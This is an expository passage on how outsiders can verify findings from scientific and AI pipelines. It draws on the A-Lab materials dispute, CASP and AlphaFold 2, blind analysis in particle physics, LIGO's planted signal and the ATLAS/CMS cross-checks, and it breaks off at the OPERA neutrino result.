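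A few hundred examples are enough to estimate fairly well how often a given rule is wrong. It's harder to know that no other rule in the class would do much better, but a prover can help. Suppose the rule is a cutoff on a blood test, and doctors class everyone above it as ill. The prover proposes a cutoff and claims that 4 percent of all patients are ill but below it, and another 4 percent are healthy but above it. If so, the rule is wrong for 8 percent. Any higher cutoff would still miss the first group, and any lower one would still misclassify the second. So every cutoff is wrong for at least 4 percent, and the proposed one makes at most twice as many errors as the best. To check this, the verifier only has to estimate the two percentages.

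Goldwasser and her colleagues extended this to rules with d separate cutoffs, such as one for each of d groups of patients. Learning a good rule of this kind takes a number of samples proportional to d. Their verifier needs a number proportional to the square root of d, apart from logarithmic factors, and is guaranteed an error rate of at most about twice the best. If d is 10,000, learning takes roughly 10,000 samples and verifying takes roughly 100, each multiplied by factors that depend on ε and δ. The saving comes from a known result in statistics that testing whether a long list of percentages is right takes far fewer samples than estimating every percentage.

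Another of their protocols more closely resembles the situation of an owner with a private laboratory. The prover can ask for the label of any input, as an owner can run any experiment, but the verifier sees only random examples. For a broad class of yes-or-no functions, the verifier can still check the prover's answer after several rounds of messages.

The same paper constructs a class of rules for which verifying takes about as many samples as learning. Mutreja and Shafer later proved that verification always needs at least roughly the square root of d samples, where d is a standard measure of the class's complexity. The known protocols also cover only simple, exactly defined classes of rules, and most models in a modern pipeline don't belong to such a class.

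When one company controls the pipeline, the verifier's need for samples is probably the most serious limit. The verifier must draw examples from the same source as the prover, without the prover choosing them. If the finding comes from private hospital records, an outsider who receives a hand-picked file has no guarantee. A rule that predicts well may still reflect a quirk in how the hospitals collected the data, since the prover's and verifier's samples would both contain it.

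### How many outputs to test

When a pipeline produces a long list of results that can each be checked, a checker can test a random sample. If a fraction p of the results is bad, the chance that n randomly picked results are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5 percent bad and 59 picks, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485, so the checker finds at least one bad result with just over 95 percent probability. For other small error rates, the checker needs roughly 3/p picks to reach 95 percent, which means 299 picks at an error rate of 1 percent and about 3,000 at one in a thousand.

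If all 59 turn out to be good, the error rate is probably below 5 percent, but a list of 10,000 outputs could still contain several hundred errors. A user who needs one particular output to be right should have that one tested.

The formula also assumes that the owner hands over the complete list first and that the checker then picks from it. With the full list of Claude's protein binder designs, for example, an outside laboratory could produce and test a random sample to estimate the hit rate. If the list left out the failures, the estimate would be too high, and taking a larger random sample from the same list would not correct it.

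The last assumption is that the test detects bad outputs. In mathematics and program search it nearly always does, and running it takes almost no effort. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Chemistry has the same difficulty, and a dispute over a robot laboratory shows how much trouble it can cause.

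### The A-Lab's compounds

The A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted over 17 days.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystals whose stability researchers have calculated by computer, and the team cross-checked them against similar calculations by Google DeepMind. Models trained on published chemistry proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, ground up the product, and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of peaks produced when X-rays scatter off a crystal. Two machine learning models used the peaks to identify the compounds in the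 powder. Software then confirmed the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. The A-Lab counted an attempt as a success if the target made up more than half of the powder, and otherwise tried another recipe. It tested 355 recipes, and 37 percent worked.

A diffraction pattern looks like a certificate, since the owner can publish it and any crystallographer can examine it. Soon after the A-Lab paper was published, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, examined its patterns and wrote on social media that the paper had "very serious problems", according to Chemistry World (2024). Leslie Schoop of Princeton then joined him for a full analysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that analysis,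 concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

They went through 43 products, including two that people had helped to make by hand. By their reading of the A-Lab's own classification, 36 of these were successes and seven were partial successes, with less than half of the powder being the target. In 35 of the 36 successes they found at least one of four errors:

- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one so badly that it could not show what was in the powder.
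- In 8, the A-Lab's team had fitted a different crystal structure from the one that it had set out to make.
- In 24, the team had no evidence that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version of the compound.
- In 3, the compound was correctly identified but already in the standard database of known crystals.

The 24 cases with no evidence of order are the most informative about automated discovery. In many crystals, two kinds of metal atom share the same set of positions at random. This disorder is awkward to calculate, and the Materials Project contains only crystals in which each kind of atom has its own positions. The database therefore listed ordered versions of many known disordered compounds as if they were new. When the robots made the known compound, its pattern was often close enough to that of the ordered version for the software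 to report a success.

Sometimes the published X-ray diffraction pattern was enough to identify the product. The ordered form of one target, the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄, should produce peaks that the disordered form lacks. Leeman and colleagues found no such peaks and concluded that the A-Lab had made an ordinary mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides in one crystal, which chemists have studied for years. Five other targets were lead antimony oxides, and chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For the one containing tin, the ordered and disordered forms have almost identical patterns, so powder X-ray diffraction could not distinguish them. Leeman and colleagues preferred the known compound, arguing that nobody should infer a new material when a known one explains the data.

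Running the A-Lab for another 17 days would only have repeated this mistake, but a spot check would have found it very quickly, provided the checker was a solid-state chemist who knew about disorder. The mistake affected 24 of 36 compounds, so a random sample of three would have had about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them. Chemistry World quotes Susan Latturner of Florida State University, who thought the approach deserved a prominent publication but wanted "a knowledgeable human" to analyse the data until AI systems could handle mixed sites.

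### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the laboratory had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve without human help. This is a fair description of an engineering project, but it doesn't answer the objection. A reader who wants to know whether a compound is new has no reason to accept a less reliable analysis because a machine did it.

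In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation" and meant only that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Their manual reanalysis of the patterns, which reviewers assessed, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

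The article by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, with "inorganic" replacing "novel". It now reports 36 successes among 57 targets, a rate of 63 percent instead of 71. A new sentence counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version. This definition removes much of the disagreement about whether the A-Lab had made its targets, because the disordered compounds that Leeman and colleagues had recognised now count as successes.

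The critics were right about novelty, and "misinterpretation" is a generous word for what happened. The 2023 text explained that the targets were new to the laboratory's algorithms, but it also stated that, as far as the team knew, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58, a claim about science in general. The corrected text omits that claim. A one-line summary above the corrected article still credits the A-Lab with discovering 41 novel compounds, so a hurried reader can still get the original impression.

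The correction supports the more modest conclusion that the robots usually made something close to what they set out to make. For each of the 36 compounds, the manual analysis could fit the measured pattern properly only by including the target. Many of the powders also contained large amounts of other substances. This makes the target's composition harder to confirm by chemical analysis, because most such methods average over the whole sample.

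*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) argues that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one, and cites the correction in support. The A-Lab's dates support this view. The robots worked for 17 days, the critics' analysis appeared in a journal more than three months after the article, and the correction took almost 26 months. This was also a favourable case for checking, because the team had published its diffraction patterns and any laboratory with a furnace could have tried the recipes.

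Several crystals can produce the same diffraction pattern, so checking one is less conclusive than checking a factor or a Lean proof. To show that a compound is new, the owner must also rule out every known material that might explain the peaks, and no single measurement does that. The critics had only pictures of the patterns, which made their job harder than necessary. They used software to turn the plots back into numbers, and when the green dots marking the measurements were hard to extract, they rebuilt the data from the fitted curve and the leftover error. Anyone checking such a claim should ask for the original numerical files, the instrument settings and a list of the known compounds the owner tried to fit before declaring a new one.

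## Testing the pipeline on questions whose answers are hidden from its owner

The A-Lab's critics had to examine its compounds one at a time. A checker who wants to know how far to trust a pipeline's next finding can test the pipeline itself by sending its owner a set of questions. The owner runs the pipeline on them and returns its answers. This works even if the checker can't see inside the pipeline, as long as the checker controls who knows the right answers.

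Hiding the answers from the pipeline's owner is difficult because anyone who knows them can reveal them unintentionally. In the early twentieth century, a horse named Hans seemed able to add, pawing the ground until he reached the sum. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* recounts that Hans still got most of the sums right after sceptics sent his trainer out of the room. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged a trial in which nobody present knew both numbers, and Hans failed. He had been reading cues that the onlookers gave unknowingly. Whoever passes the questions to the owner should therefore not know the answers either.

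### The procedure

1. Outsiders choose the questions, which should resemble the cases that the owner's claim covers. The best questions are those that nobody can answer yet but that an experiment will soon settle.
2. The outsiders keep the answers from the owner and from anyone in contact with the owner.
3. They fix the scoring before any answers arrive, and give the same questions to rival methods for comparison.
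4. They accept one submission per question. An owner who can resubmit after seeing a score can find the answer by trial and error.
5. They publish every score, including failures and withdrawals.

Even a short test can be strong evidence. Suppose an owner claims that its pipeline is right 95 percent of the time, and a sceptic says 50 percent. The pipeline then answers 20 unrelated questions correctly. The probability of this result is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, if the owner is right and about one in a million if the sceptic is right, a likelihood ratio of about 376,000. If the sceptic had said 90 percent, the ratio would be only about 3, so distinguishing a very good pipeline from a fairly good one takes many more questions.

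### CASP and AlphaFold 2

In 2020 a test of this kind established the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, a program that only its owner, DeepMind, could run at the time. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories can measure structures, but the work is slow and often fails.

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures, yet their methods did poorly in practice. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure. In response to these doubtful claims, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started the contest CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994, and it has run every two years since. The organisers collect the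 sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have not released or are still working out. Teams submit predictions, and assessors who know each team only by a number compare the predictions with the measured structures.

The main score, GDT-TS, compares the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one, find what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, and average the four percentages. A score of about 20 means the model is largely random, and about 50 means the overall fold is right. Above 80, more and more of the details are correct, and above 95, the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

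AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Even for the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best models scored below 60. *Protein Structure Prediction* uses another scale, the TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match, and reports averages across 87 targets of 0.91 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.74 for the best rival. For the 23 targets without a usable known structure to copy from, the averages were 0.84 and 0.61, so AlphaFold 2 can't have done well simply by adapting the structures of related proteins.

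The scores were so high that the assessors suspected fraud. At a meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, proposed a way to find out. For almost a decade they had been unable to work out the structure of a protein from a microbe's cell membrane using their X-ray data. Calculating a structure requires both the strength of each diffracted beam and its phase, which is how its waves line up with those of the other beams, but X-ray detectors record only the strength. Crystallographers can estimate the phases from a model of the protein, but only if the model is already very close to the real structure.

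AlphaFold 2's models were accurate enough to readily solve the structure from the X-ray data. The other teams' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors. DeepMind could not have stolen the answer, because nobody had it yet. The X-ray data also tested the prediction independently of CASP's score.

### What the contest left unproved

DeepMind entered CASP as a "human" group, according to *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, so its scores measure the combined performance of the program and the company's staff. Human groups may intervene by hand and consult the predictions of automatic servers, which compete in a separate category and must answer within 72 hours. Human groups get two weeks for most targets according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, or three according to *Protein structure prediction by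 AlphaFold2*.

Entrants often borrowed each other's predictions. For the membrane protein, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted the output of the same public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, as their best answer. DeepMind can't have got its lead that way, because no other group had a model as good. But its staff might have steered the program in ways that a later user could not copy.

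That doubt mostly went away once outsiders could run AlphaFold 2 themselves. At the next CASP, in 2022, standard runs of the released AlphaFold 2 served as a control. According to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, they performed only slightly worse than the best entries, many of which were by then fully automatic. DeepMind initially prevented outsiders from checking AlphaFold 3 in the same way by withholding the code.

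The contest also covered less than the phrase "solving protein folding" suggests. Lupas and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2 can deduce the structure of most proteins if the protein is folded and the program has access to the sequence and structure databases. It had not shown how a protein reaches its shape, how the shape changes, or what the protein binds to, and nobody could answer those questions from its scores in the contest.

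### Hiding the result from the owner's analysts

When an experiment is the first of its kind, no outsider has an answer to hide from its owner. The owner can still use blind analysis, which hides the result from the people or models analysing the data until they have settled every choice about the analysis. This is meant to keep them from looking for mistakes only until the result seems right.

Einstein seems to have been misled by knowing what result to expect. In 1915 he and W. J. de Haas magnetised an iron cylinder and measured how much it twisted, to test a theory about the source of its magnetism. The theory predicted a ratio of 1, and they reported 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. *Blind Analyses* (Oser, 2010) explains that they knew of several disturbing effects but believed they had them under control once the result agreed with the theory.

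Very small adjustments to an analysis can produce a false discovery. Klein and Roodman give an example with 2,500 background events, the ordinary events among which physicists look for a signal. Ten filters should each keep 90 percent of the events they receive, leaving about 872 at the end, give or take 30 by chance. If the analysts adjust each filter to keep just 1 percent more events than it should, the total rises by about 10 percent, or 91 events. This excess looks like a new particle because it is three times the normal chance variation.

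Oser describes a simulation of much the same thing, in which an imaginary student adjusts ten filters, each within a range that theory allows, to get the strongest signal. In 1,000 sets of fake data with no signal, this raised the chance of a result at least three standard deviations above background from 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

### The Stanford search for free quarks

Quarks, which make up protons and neutrons, carry one-third or two-thirds of an electron's charge, and physicists believe they never occur alone. In 1981 William Fairbank's group at Stanford published evidence that seemed to contradict this. The group levitated tiny niobium balls and inferred their charge from how they moved in an oscillating electric field. Of 39 measurements, 14 showed the fractional charge of a quark.

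The physicists could see the resulting charge while they decided which runs to accept and which corrections to apply. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested having the computer add a secret random number to each charge, which the group would subtract only after making every decision. A ball with no net charge might then appear as 0.41 and a ball with a charge of one-third as 0.12, so nobody could favour the runs with quarks in them.

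Accounts differ on what happened next. Junk and Lyons say only that no further results from the experiment were published. Oser says that the group tried the method on new data and that the charges no longer clustered at thirds. A blog post, *The Strange Story of Free Fractional Charge* (2013), cites a 1988 paper by the group and says the blind results came with disclaimers that the students had set up the apparatus wrongly, which could equally explain why the results were inconclusive.

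If the blog is right, the blind run is weak evidence against the original result, since a badly adjusted apparatus might miss quarks that were present. Other evidence against the result is stronger. Meyer, Cabrera and Michelson (2011), in *William Martin Fairbank Sr*, report that the first student on the project concluded that systematic errors prevented a reliable result, and that a later student with the same apparatus could not reproduce the fractional charges. *Large bulk matter search for fractional charge particles* reports that another group used a different kind of levitation on more than four times as much niobium and found no fractional charges. Physicists generally reject the Stanford result, but nobody has explained it. Selection of data by hopeful analysts is a plausible but unproven cause.

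### Ways of blinding an analysis

Physicists now use several methods, and the right one depends on what the experiment measures:

- **Hiding the signal region.** A team looking for a rare event often knows where on a graph it would appear. Nobody looks at that part of the graph until the team has fixed its filters and estimated the background. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, traces this to a search for a forbidden particle decay, and adds that the hidden box should be a little larger than the signal region, so that its final edges are also chosen blind.
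- **Hiding the number.** The KTeV experiment measured a small quantity x, but its software displayed either x + C or −x + C. The constant C and the choice of sign were both random and secret. Because of the sign, the analysts could not even tell whether a correction had moved the true result up or down. They removed the disguise one week before announcing the value.
- **Holding back data.** The analysts develop their method on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. Oser shows the results of a group that thought it had found a new particle in collisions of heavy ions, until it divided a new data set in this way.
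- **Adding or removing events.** The SNO experiment, which counted neutrons knocked loose by neutrinos from the Sun, mixed in an unknown number of extra neutrons and hid an unknown fraction of the real ones.

Junk and Lyons note that hiding a signal region relies on the good faith of the physicists who promise not to look. In a large collaboration, colleagues would probably notice someone who broke the promise. A single owner has no such colleagues, so an outsider should hold the secret number or the reserved data and release it only after receiving the final analysis code. If a model does the analysis, the secret should also be stored where the model cannot access it.

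Klein and Roodman stress that blinding removes only the analysts' unintended bias, not systematic error or fraud. They also take seriously the objection that a team limited to a planned analysis may miss something unexpected, though leaving part of the data open for exploration reduces that risk.

A checker learns little from the word "blind" in a paper. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (Chekanov, 2021) argues that physicists apply the technique inconsistently and that their articles often fail to explain how strict it was. A checker should ask what the owner hid, from whom and until when, and what changed after the result was revealed. A later change may be an honest correction. If a team discovers a mistake after removing the blinding, Oser advises it to publish both the blind answer and the corrected one, and to explain the change.

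### LIGO's planted signal

Physicists can also test a whole organisation by planting a false discovery. LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time that nobody had detected directly by 2010. Their members agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the detectors. There might be several fake signals or none, and the answer would be kept in a sealed envelope.

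On 16 September 2010, LIGO's detectors picked up a fake signal, planted as a test, that looked like two massive objects spiralling together. Hundreds of scientists spent six months analysing it without knowing whether it was real. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and they wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, with about 300 people in the room and another 100 connected by video, they voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. The director of the LIGO Laboratory then opened the envelope that revealed the signal was fake.

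The analysts found the planted signal but got some details wrong. They thought it came from two black holes rather than a neutron star and a black hole, and they placed it in the wrong part of the sky. According to LIGO, the people who set the test caused these errors by using old software with two bugs. Once the team allowed for the bugs, the analysis gave the right values. Anyone who sets a hidden-answer test should have someone else verify the answers first.

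The exercise tested things that sending questions to a computer program could not test, such as whether hundreds of people could agree on what counted as enough evidence. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, who both worked on the analysis, write in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that the possibility of a fake gave everyone a reason to doubt their first opinion, whether hopeful or sceptical. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, the collaboration reused the 2010 checklist. It also searched the data channels that would have recorded a planted signal and found no sign of one.

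One planted signal shows that a team can recognise a strong signal, but gives little information about how often the team would announce a false one. To measure that, a checker could feed the pipeline scrambled data, in which any real effect has been destroyed, and count the discoveries it reports. Katsavounidis (2021), in *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”*, notes that drills with planted signals take staff time and delay publication, and warns that analysts may search less eagerly if they suspect a fake.

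### How hidden-answer tests fail

The most obvious danger is that answers leak. AI models have made this worse, because a model may have been trained on a published answer without its owner knowing. CASP avoids this by using protein structures that are not yet public. Old questions are less safe, even when their answers are well guarded, because similar questions and their answers may have been published.

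The questions can leak too. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, includes public puzzles that anyone may practise on. Contestants who hand over their programs are tested on a private set, on computers with no internet connection, so they never see the puzzles. Commercial models run on their owners' machines, so the foundation has to send the puzzles out, and it uses a separate "semi-private" set for them. Testing a pipeline that only its owner can run always requires sending the questions to the owner. The checker should assume that the owner may have kept every question, and should write new ones for the next test.

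An owner can also choose which tests to enter. Suppose a pipeline is no better than its 19 rivals and has a 1 in 20 chance of winning any contest. If it enters five contests, it has about a 23 percent chance of winning at least one, and the owner can leave the losses out of any announcement. Organisers can prevent this by publishing the list of entrants before scoring starts. A checker can look for well-known tests missing from an owner's announcement.

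A good score may not carry over to the cases that matter to the user. CAPRI is a blind contest in predicting how proteins bind to one another. According to *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era*, AlphaFold got 14 targets right in one evaluation, against 7 for the best team. But 12 of the 14 came from before its public release and 2 from after, so the total doesn't show how well it did on the later targets.

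A hidden test of the A-Lab could have used unlabelled powders of known materials to check whether the software identified any as new. If the testers had picked only well-ordered crystals, the software might have passed easily and still gone on to mistake known disordered crystals for new ones. The people who choose the questions therefore need to know where the method is likely to fail.

The last problem is that a team may tune its pipeline for the test. CASP's main score counts only one atom per amino acid, so a team could in principle improve its score while getting the rest of the protein wrong. AlphaFold 2's success with the X-ray data is reassuring because DeepMind had no reason to prepare for it. Other organisers can get similar reassurance by choosing a second measure in advance and keeping it secret until the pipeline's answers are in.

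## Dividing one facility between rival teams

A hidden-answer test only works if someone knows the right answers or will soon learn them. Nobody is in that position when physicists look for an unknown particle at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and no other laboratory has a collider powerful enough to repeat the search. Instead, two rival organisations use the same machine with separate detectors. They have caught many mistakes this way and missed some, and the owner of a pipeline could copy parts of the arrangement.

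### Two detectors and two collaborations

The LHC sends beams of protons in opposite directions round a 27-kilometre ring and collides them inside its detectors. ATLAS and CMS are its two general-purpose detectors, and a separate collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists runs each one. Both study the same kinds of collision but never record the same one, so a chance excess in one data set does not make an excess in the other more likely.

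The detectors also work differently. Grannis (2023) explains in *Why Two Detectors for Colliders?* that ATLAS measures the energy of photons and electrons with liquid argon, which gives a stable response. CMS uses lead tungstate crystals, which measure energy more precisely, but its physicists have to calibrate thousands of them. A fault peculiar to the crystals cannot affect ATLAS's measurements. A design study for a planned American collider, *Science Requirements and Detector Concepts for the Electron-Ion Collider* (2021), recommends two detector technologies for the same reason.

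Each collaboration keeps a result private until it is ready to release a preliminary version, so neither can steer its analysis towards the other's result. According to Junk and Lyons, large collaborations also have their own committees of statistical experts, partly because physicists fear that a rival would recommend too much caution to make their result look weaker.

Inside each collaboration, standing groups handle calibration. One might measure how well the detector identifies electrons, and another how well it recognises the sprays of particles that come from bottom quarks. Every analysis uses the calibrations these groups produce, so a team hoping to find a new particle can't adjust the energy scale in its own favour.

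Results then go through internal review. Junk and Lyons describe how this worked at CDF, one of two detectors at the Tevatron, an older collider near Chicago:

1. The analysts presented the work to a group of specialists and wrote a full public note. They answered every question, sometimes with substantial new studies, and presented the work again.
2. If the group approved, they could show the result outside the collaboration, labelled "Preliminary".
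3. A committee of colleagues who knew the topic but had not worked on the result examined the draft paper.
4. The whole collaboration could comment on the draft, usually in two rounds.
5. Anyone who still disagreed could remove their name from the paper.

The process could take years and finds many errors, but Junk and Lyons admit that members of a collaboration can repeat the same arguments to each other until everyone believes them. Grannis adds that the wish to speak with one voice tends to suppress dissent. *ILC Reference Design Report Volume 4* (2007), a plan for another collider, says that parallel analyses within one collaboration have often failed to settle important results.

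These documents argue for building second detectors, so their authors had reason to stress the dangers of having only one. But Grannis, a founder of the Tevatron's other detector, D0, gives specific examples. In 1996 CDF reported more high-energy jets than theory predicted, which might have meant that quarks have smaller parts, but D0 then found no excess. In 2011 CDF announced signs of a new particle with a mass of about 145 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV). D0's data ruled it out, with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

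D0 made mistakes too. It reported a mass of 6,165 ± 16 MeV (thousandths of a GeV) for a particle called the Ωb, while CDF and later an LHC experiment found 6,048 ± 4 MeV. When D0 added more data, its signal disappeared. D0 found no error in its work but told readers to disregard the result.

A second detector can check only what it can measure. D0 could reverse the direction of its magnets, which cancelled most of the false differences between positive and negative particles. It used this to measure an asymmetry between pairs of muons (heavy relatives of the electron) and got a result 3.6 standard deviations from what theory predicted. No other experiment could make the measurement that way, and Grannis describes the result as still unresolved.

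### What outsiders can get

Physicists outside a collaboration can increasingly get its likelihood functions, which give the probability of the recorded data for any chosen values of the quantities in an analysis, such as a particle's mass and hundreds of details about the detector. Participants at a CERN workshop agreed unanimously in 2000 to publish likelihood functions, but ATLAS only started in 2020, according to Symmetry's *ATLAS releases ‘full orchestra’ of analysis instruments*.

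An outsider can use a published likelihood to redo the last statistical step, or to test another theory that fits the same statistical model. Junk and Lyons point out that this reuses the results of the earlier steps without repeating them. If the collaboration calibrated the detector wrongly, both the likelihood and the outsider's result contain the mistake.

CERN also releases some of the underlying data. Reanalysing them used to take months of skilled work, but AI agents have made it much cheaper. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude short instructions and archived data from CMS and an older detector, ALEPH. A person intervened only when the agents asked for permission to look at the hidden result. Each analysis took roughly ten hours on a $200-a-month subscription.

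Moreno and colleagues could compare nine numbers with published values, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations. The ninth, a property of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low because the agents had not fully corrected for how they selected events.

Agreement with a published result can be weak evidence. One analysis measured how often Higgs bosons decay into particles called taus, as a fraction of the predicted rate. CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41, and the agents got 1.20 ± 1.13. With an uncertainty that large, their result barely distinguishes the predicted rate from no decays. The agents' first answer was 0.34 ± 1.20, and it moved towards the expected value only after they improved an estimate of the background. The improvement was probably right, but they made it after seeing the first answer.

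Much of the uncertainty came from the data. The public release covers only part of what CMS recorded, and outsiders often lack the special calibrations CMS made for itself. Moreno and colleagues estimated that full data, more simulation and CMS's precision on systematic errors would cut the uncertainty to about 0.65. The remaining gap came from the design of the analysis.

Even a complete release would leave out most collisions, because about a billion a second take place inside ATLAS or CMS and software keeps at most about a thousand of them. The rest are lost, so nobody can later check whether the software discarded the wrong ones. Outsiders also lack colleagues who know the detector's quirks. Junk and Lyons warn that outsiders can easily miss a correction that internal reviewers would have spotted.

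### The arithmetic of shared error

How much a second team adds depends on how closely its errors resemble the first team's. Suppose k teams estimate the same quantity, each estimate has variance σ², and the errors of any two teams have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical apart from scale.

The variance of the sum of the k errors has k terms of σ², one for each team, and k(k − 1) terms of rσ², for the pairs counted in both orders. Dividing the sum by k gives the mean, which divides the variance by k²:

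variance of the mean = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Averaging the results of two teams with unrelated errors halves the variance. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.8, the second team reduces the variance by only a tenth and the typical error by about 5 percent. Ten such teams would still leave 82 percent of the variance, and no number of them could bring it below 80 percent.

Shared error also makes the teams agree more closely. If each team's error has standard deviation σ and the two errors have correlation r, the difference between their estimates has variance 2σ²(1 − r). The typical gap is therefore about 1.4σ when the errors are unrelated but only 0.6σ when r is 0.8. Readers who judge accuracy by how closely teams agree will put the most trust in the teams that share the most error.

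The same problem affects yes-or-no findings. If each of two teams has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting an effect that isn't there, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will do so once in 10,000 times. If half of each team's risk comes from a fault in something they share, both will do so about once in 200 times, which makes their agreement about fifty times weaker as evidence.

Physicists can test whether two methods share mistakes. Karaca's *Two Senses of Experimental Robustness* describes how the CDF collaboration did this in its search for the top quark. CDF's three algorithms for recognising bottom quarks agreed with one another. The collaboration also ran them on events without bottom quarks and found that their false alarms tended to fall on different events. Karaca contrasts this with a 1967 experiment on kaon decays, where two methods gave similar answers but the physicists never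 analysed how correlated the methods were.

### The Higgs boson and the bump at 750 GeV

In July 2012 ATLAS and CMS announced a new particle, the Higgs boson. In the papers that followed, ATLAS reported a signal 5.9 standard deviations above background, and CMS reported one of 5.0, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery. ATLAS put the mass at 126.0 GeV and CMS at 125.3 GeV, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV. Grannis notes that the two teams found similar peaks in their photon-pair data even though they measured photon energy in very different ways.

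In December 2015 both collaborations presented another excess of photon pairs, this time near 750 GeV. *Bayes-factor of the ATLAS diphoton excess* (2016) gives its eventual size as 3.9 standard deviations in ATLAS and 3.4 in CMS, before allowing for all the other masses at which an excess could have appeared. Theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain it. By August 2016 the collaborations had several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared.

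Tommaso Dorigo, a member of CMS, told Physics World in "And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump" that the 750 GeV excess resembled the early signs of the Higgs in 2011. In 2015 each of the two detectors had seen an unlucky fluctuation, with no obvious failure in either. Physicists look in so many places that two fluctuations will occasionally coincide. More data confirmed the Higgs and showed that the 750 GeV excess was not a particle.

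The physicist Andrew Fowlie, who wrote the 2016 paper, calculated how much the ATLAS data should have changed people's belief in a new particle. At the height of the excitement, the data showed a fluctuation of 3.9 standard deviations, which sounds convincing, but the likelihood ratio was only about 8. This means the data made a new particle about eight times more plausible relative to the standard model, the established theory of particles. With the later data the ratio dropped to 0.7, so the evidence slightly favoured the standard model.

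Fowlie later criticised Junk and Lyons for presenting particle physics as a model for other fields. He thought they had overlooked the most obvious problem, that searches for new particles keep producing anomalies that prompt a great deal of research and then vanish. Junk and Lyons published a response. They also changed a section title from "Using p Values to Quantify Discovery Significance" to "Using the p Value as a Tool for Discovery". A p value measures how easily chance alone could produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

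The new title is more modest, but the criticism still applies. A better defence is that neither collaboration claimed to have discovered a particle at 750 GeV. Junk and Lyons acknowledge that weaker claims have vanished with more data, which is why the discovery threshold is so high. The threshold keeps most false discoveries out of the official record, but it is much less help to someone who must decide how to act on a preliminary result, as readers of a company's announcement often must.

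### Ten sightings of a particle that does not exist

The Θ⁺ was supposed to be a pentaquark, a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark. In 2003 four experiments reported evidence for it at a mass of about 1.54 GeV, with significances of 4 to 5 standard deviations. Six more experiments added support over the next couple of years. Other experiments, many with far more data, found no sign of it. One of these continued an earlier, positive experiment, using the same reaction and beam energy but collecting many more events. Physicists concluded that the Θ⁺ does not exist. The pentaquarks that an LHC experiment found in 2015 are much heavier and contain different quarks.

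Ten unrelated mistakes of this size would be very unlikely. Junk and Lyons suggest several causes, including poor estimates of the background, bad luck, and physicists choosing which events to count while they could see the effect on the peak. After the first announcements, physicists also knew where to expect the peak. The teams had separate equipment, but they shared this expectation and some bad habits, which was probably enough to correlate their errors.

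### OPERA's early neutrinos

More data did not help the OPERA collaboration. In September 2011 it reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to its detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team had analysed the data blind, and the uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, which made this a six-sigma result.

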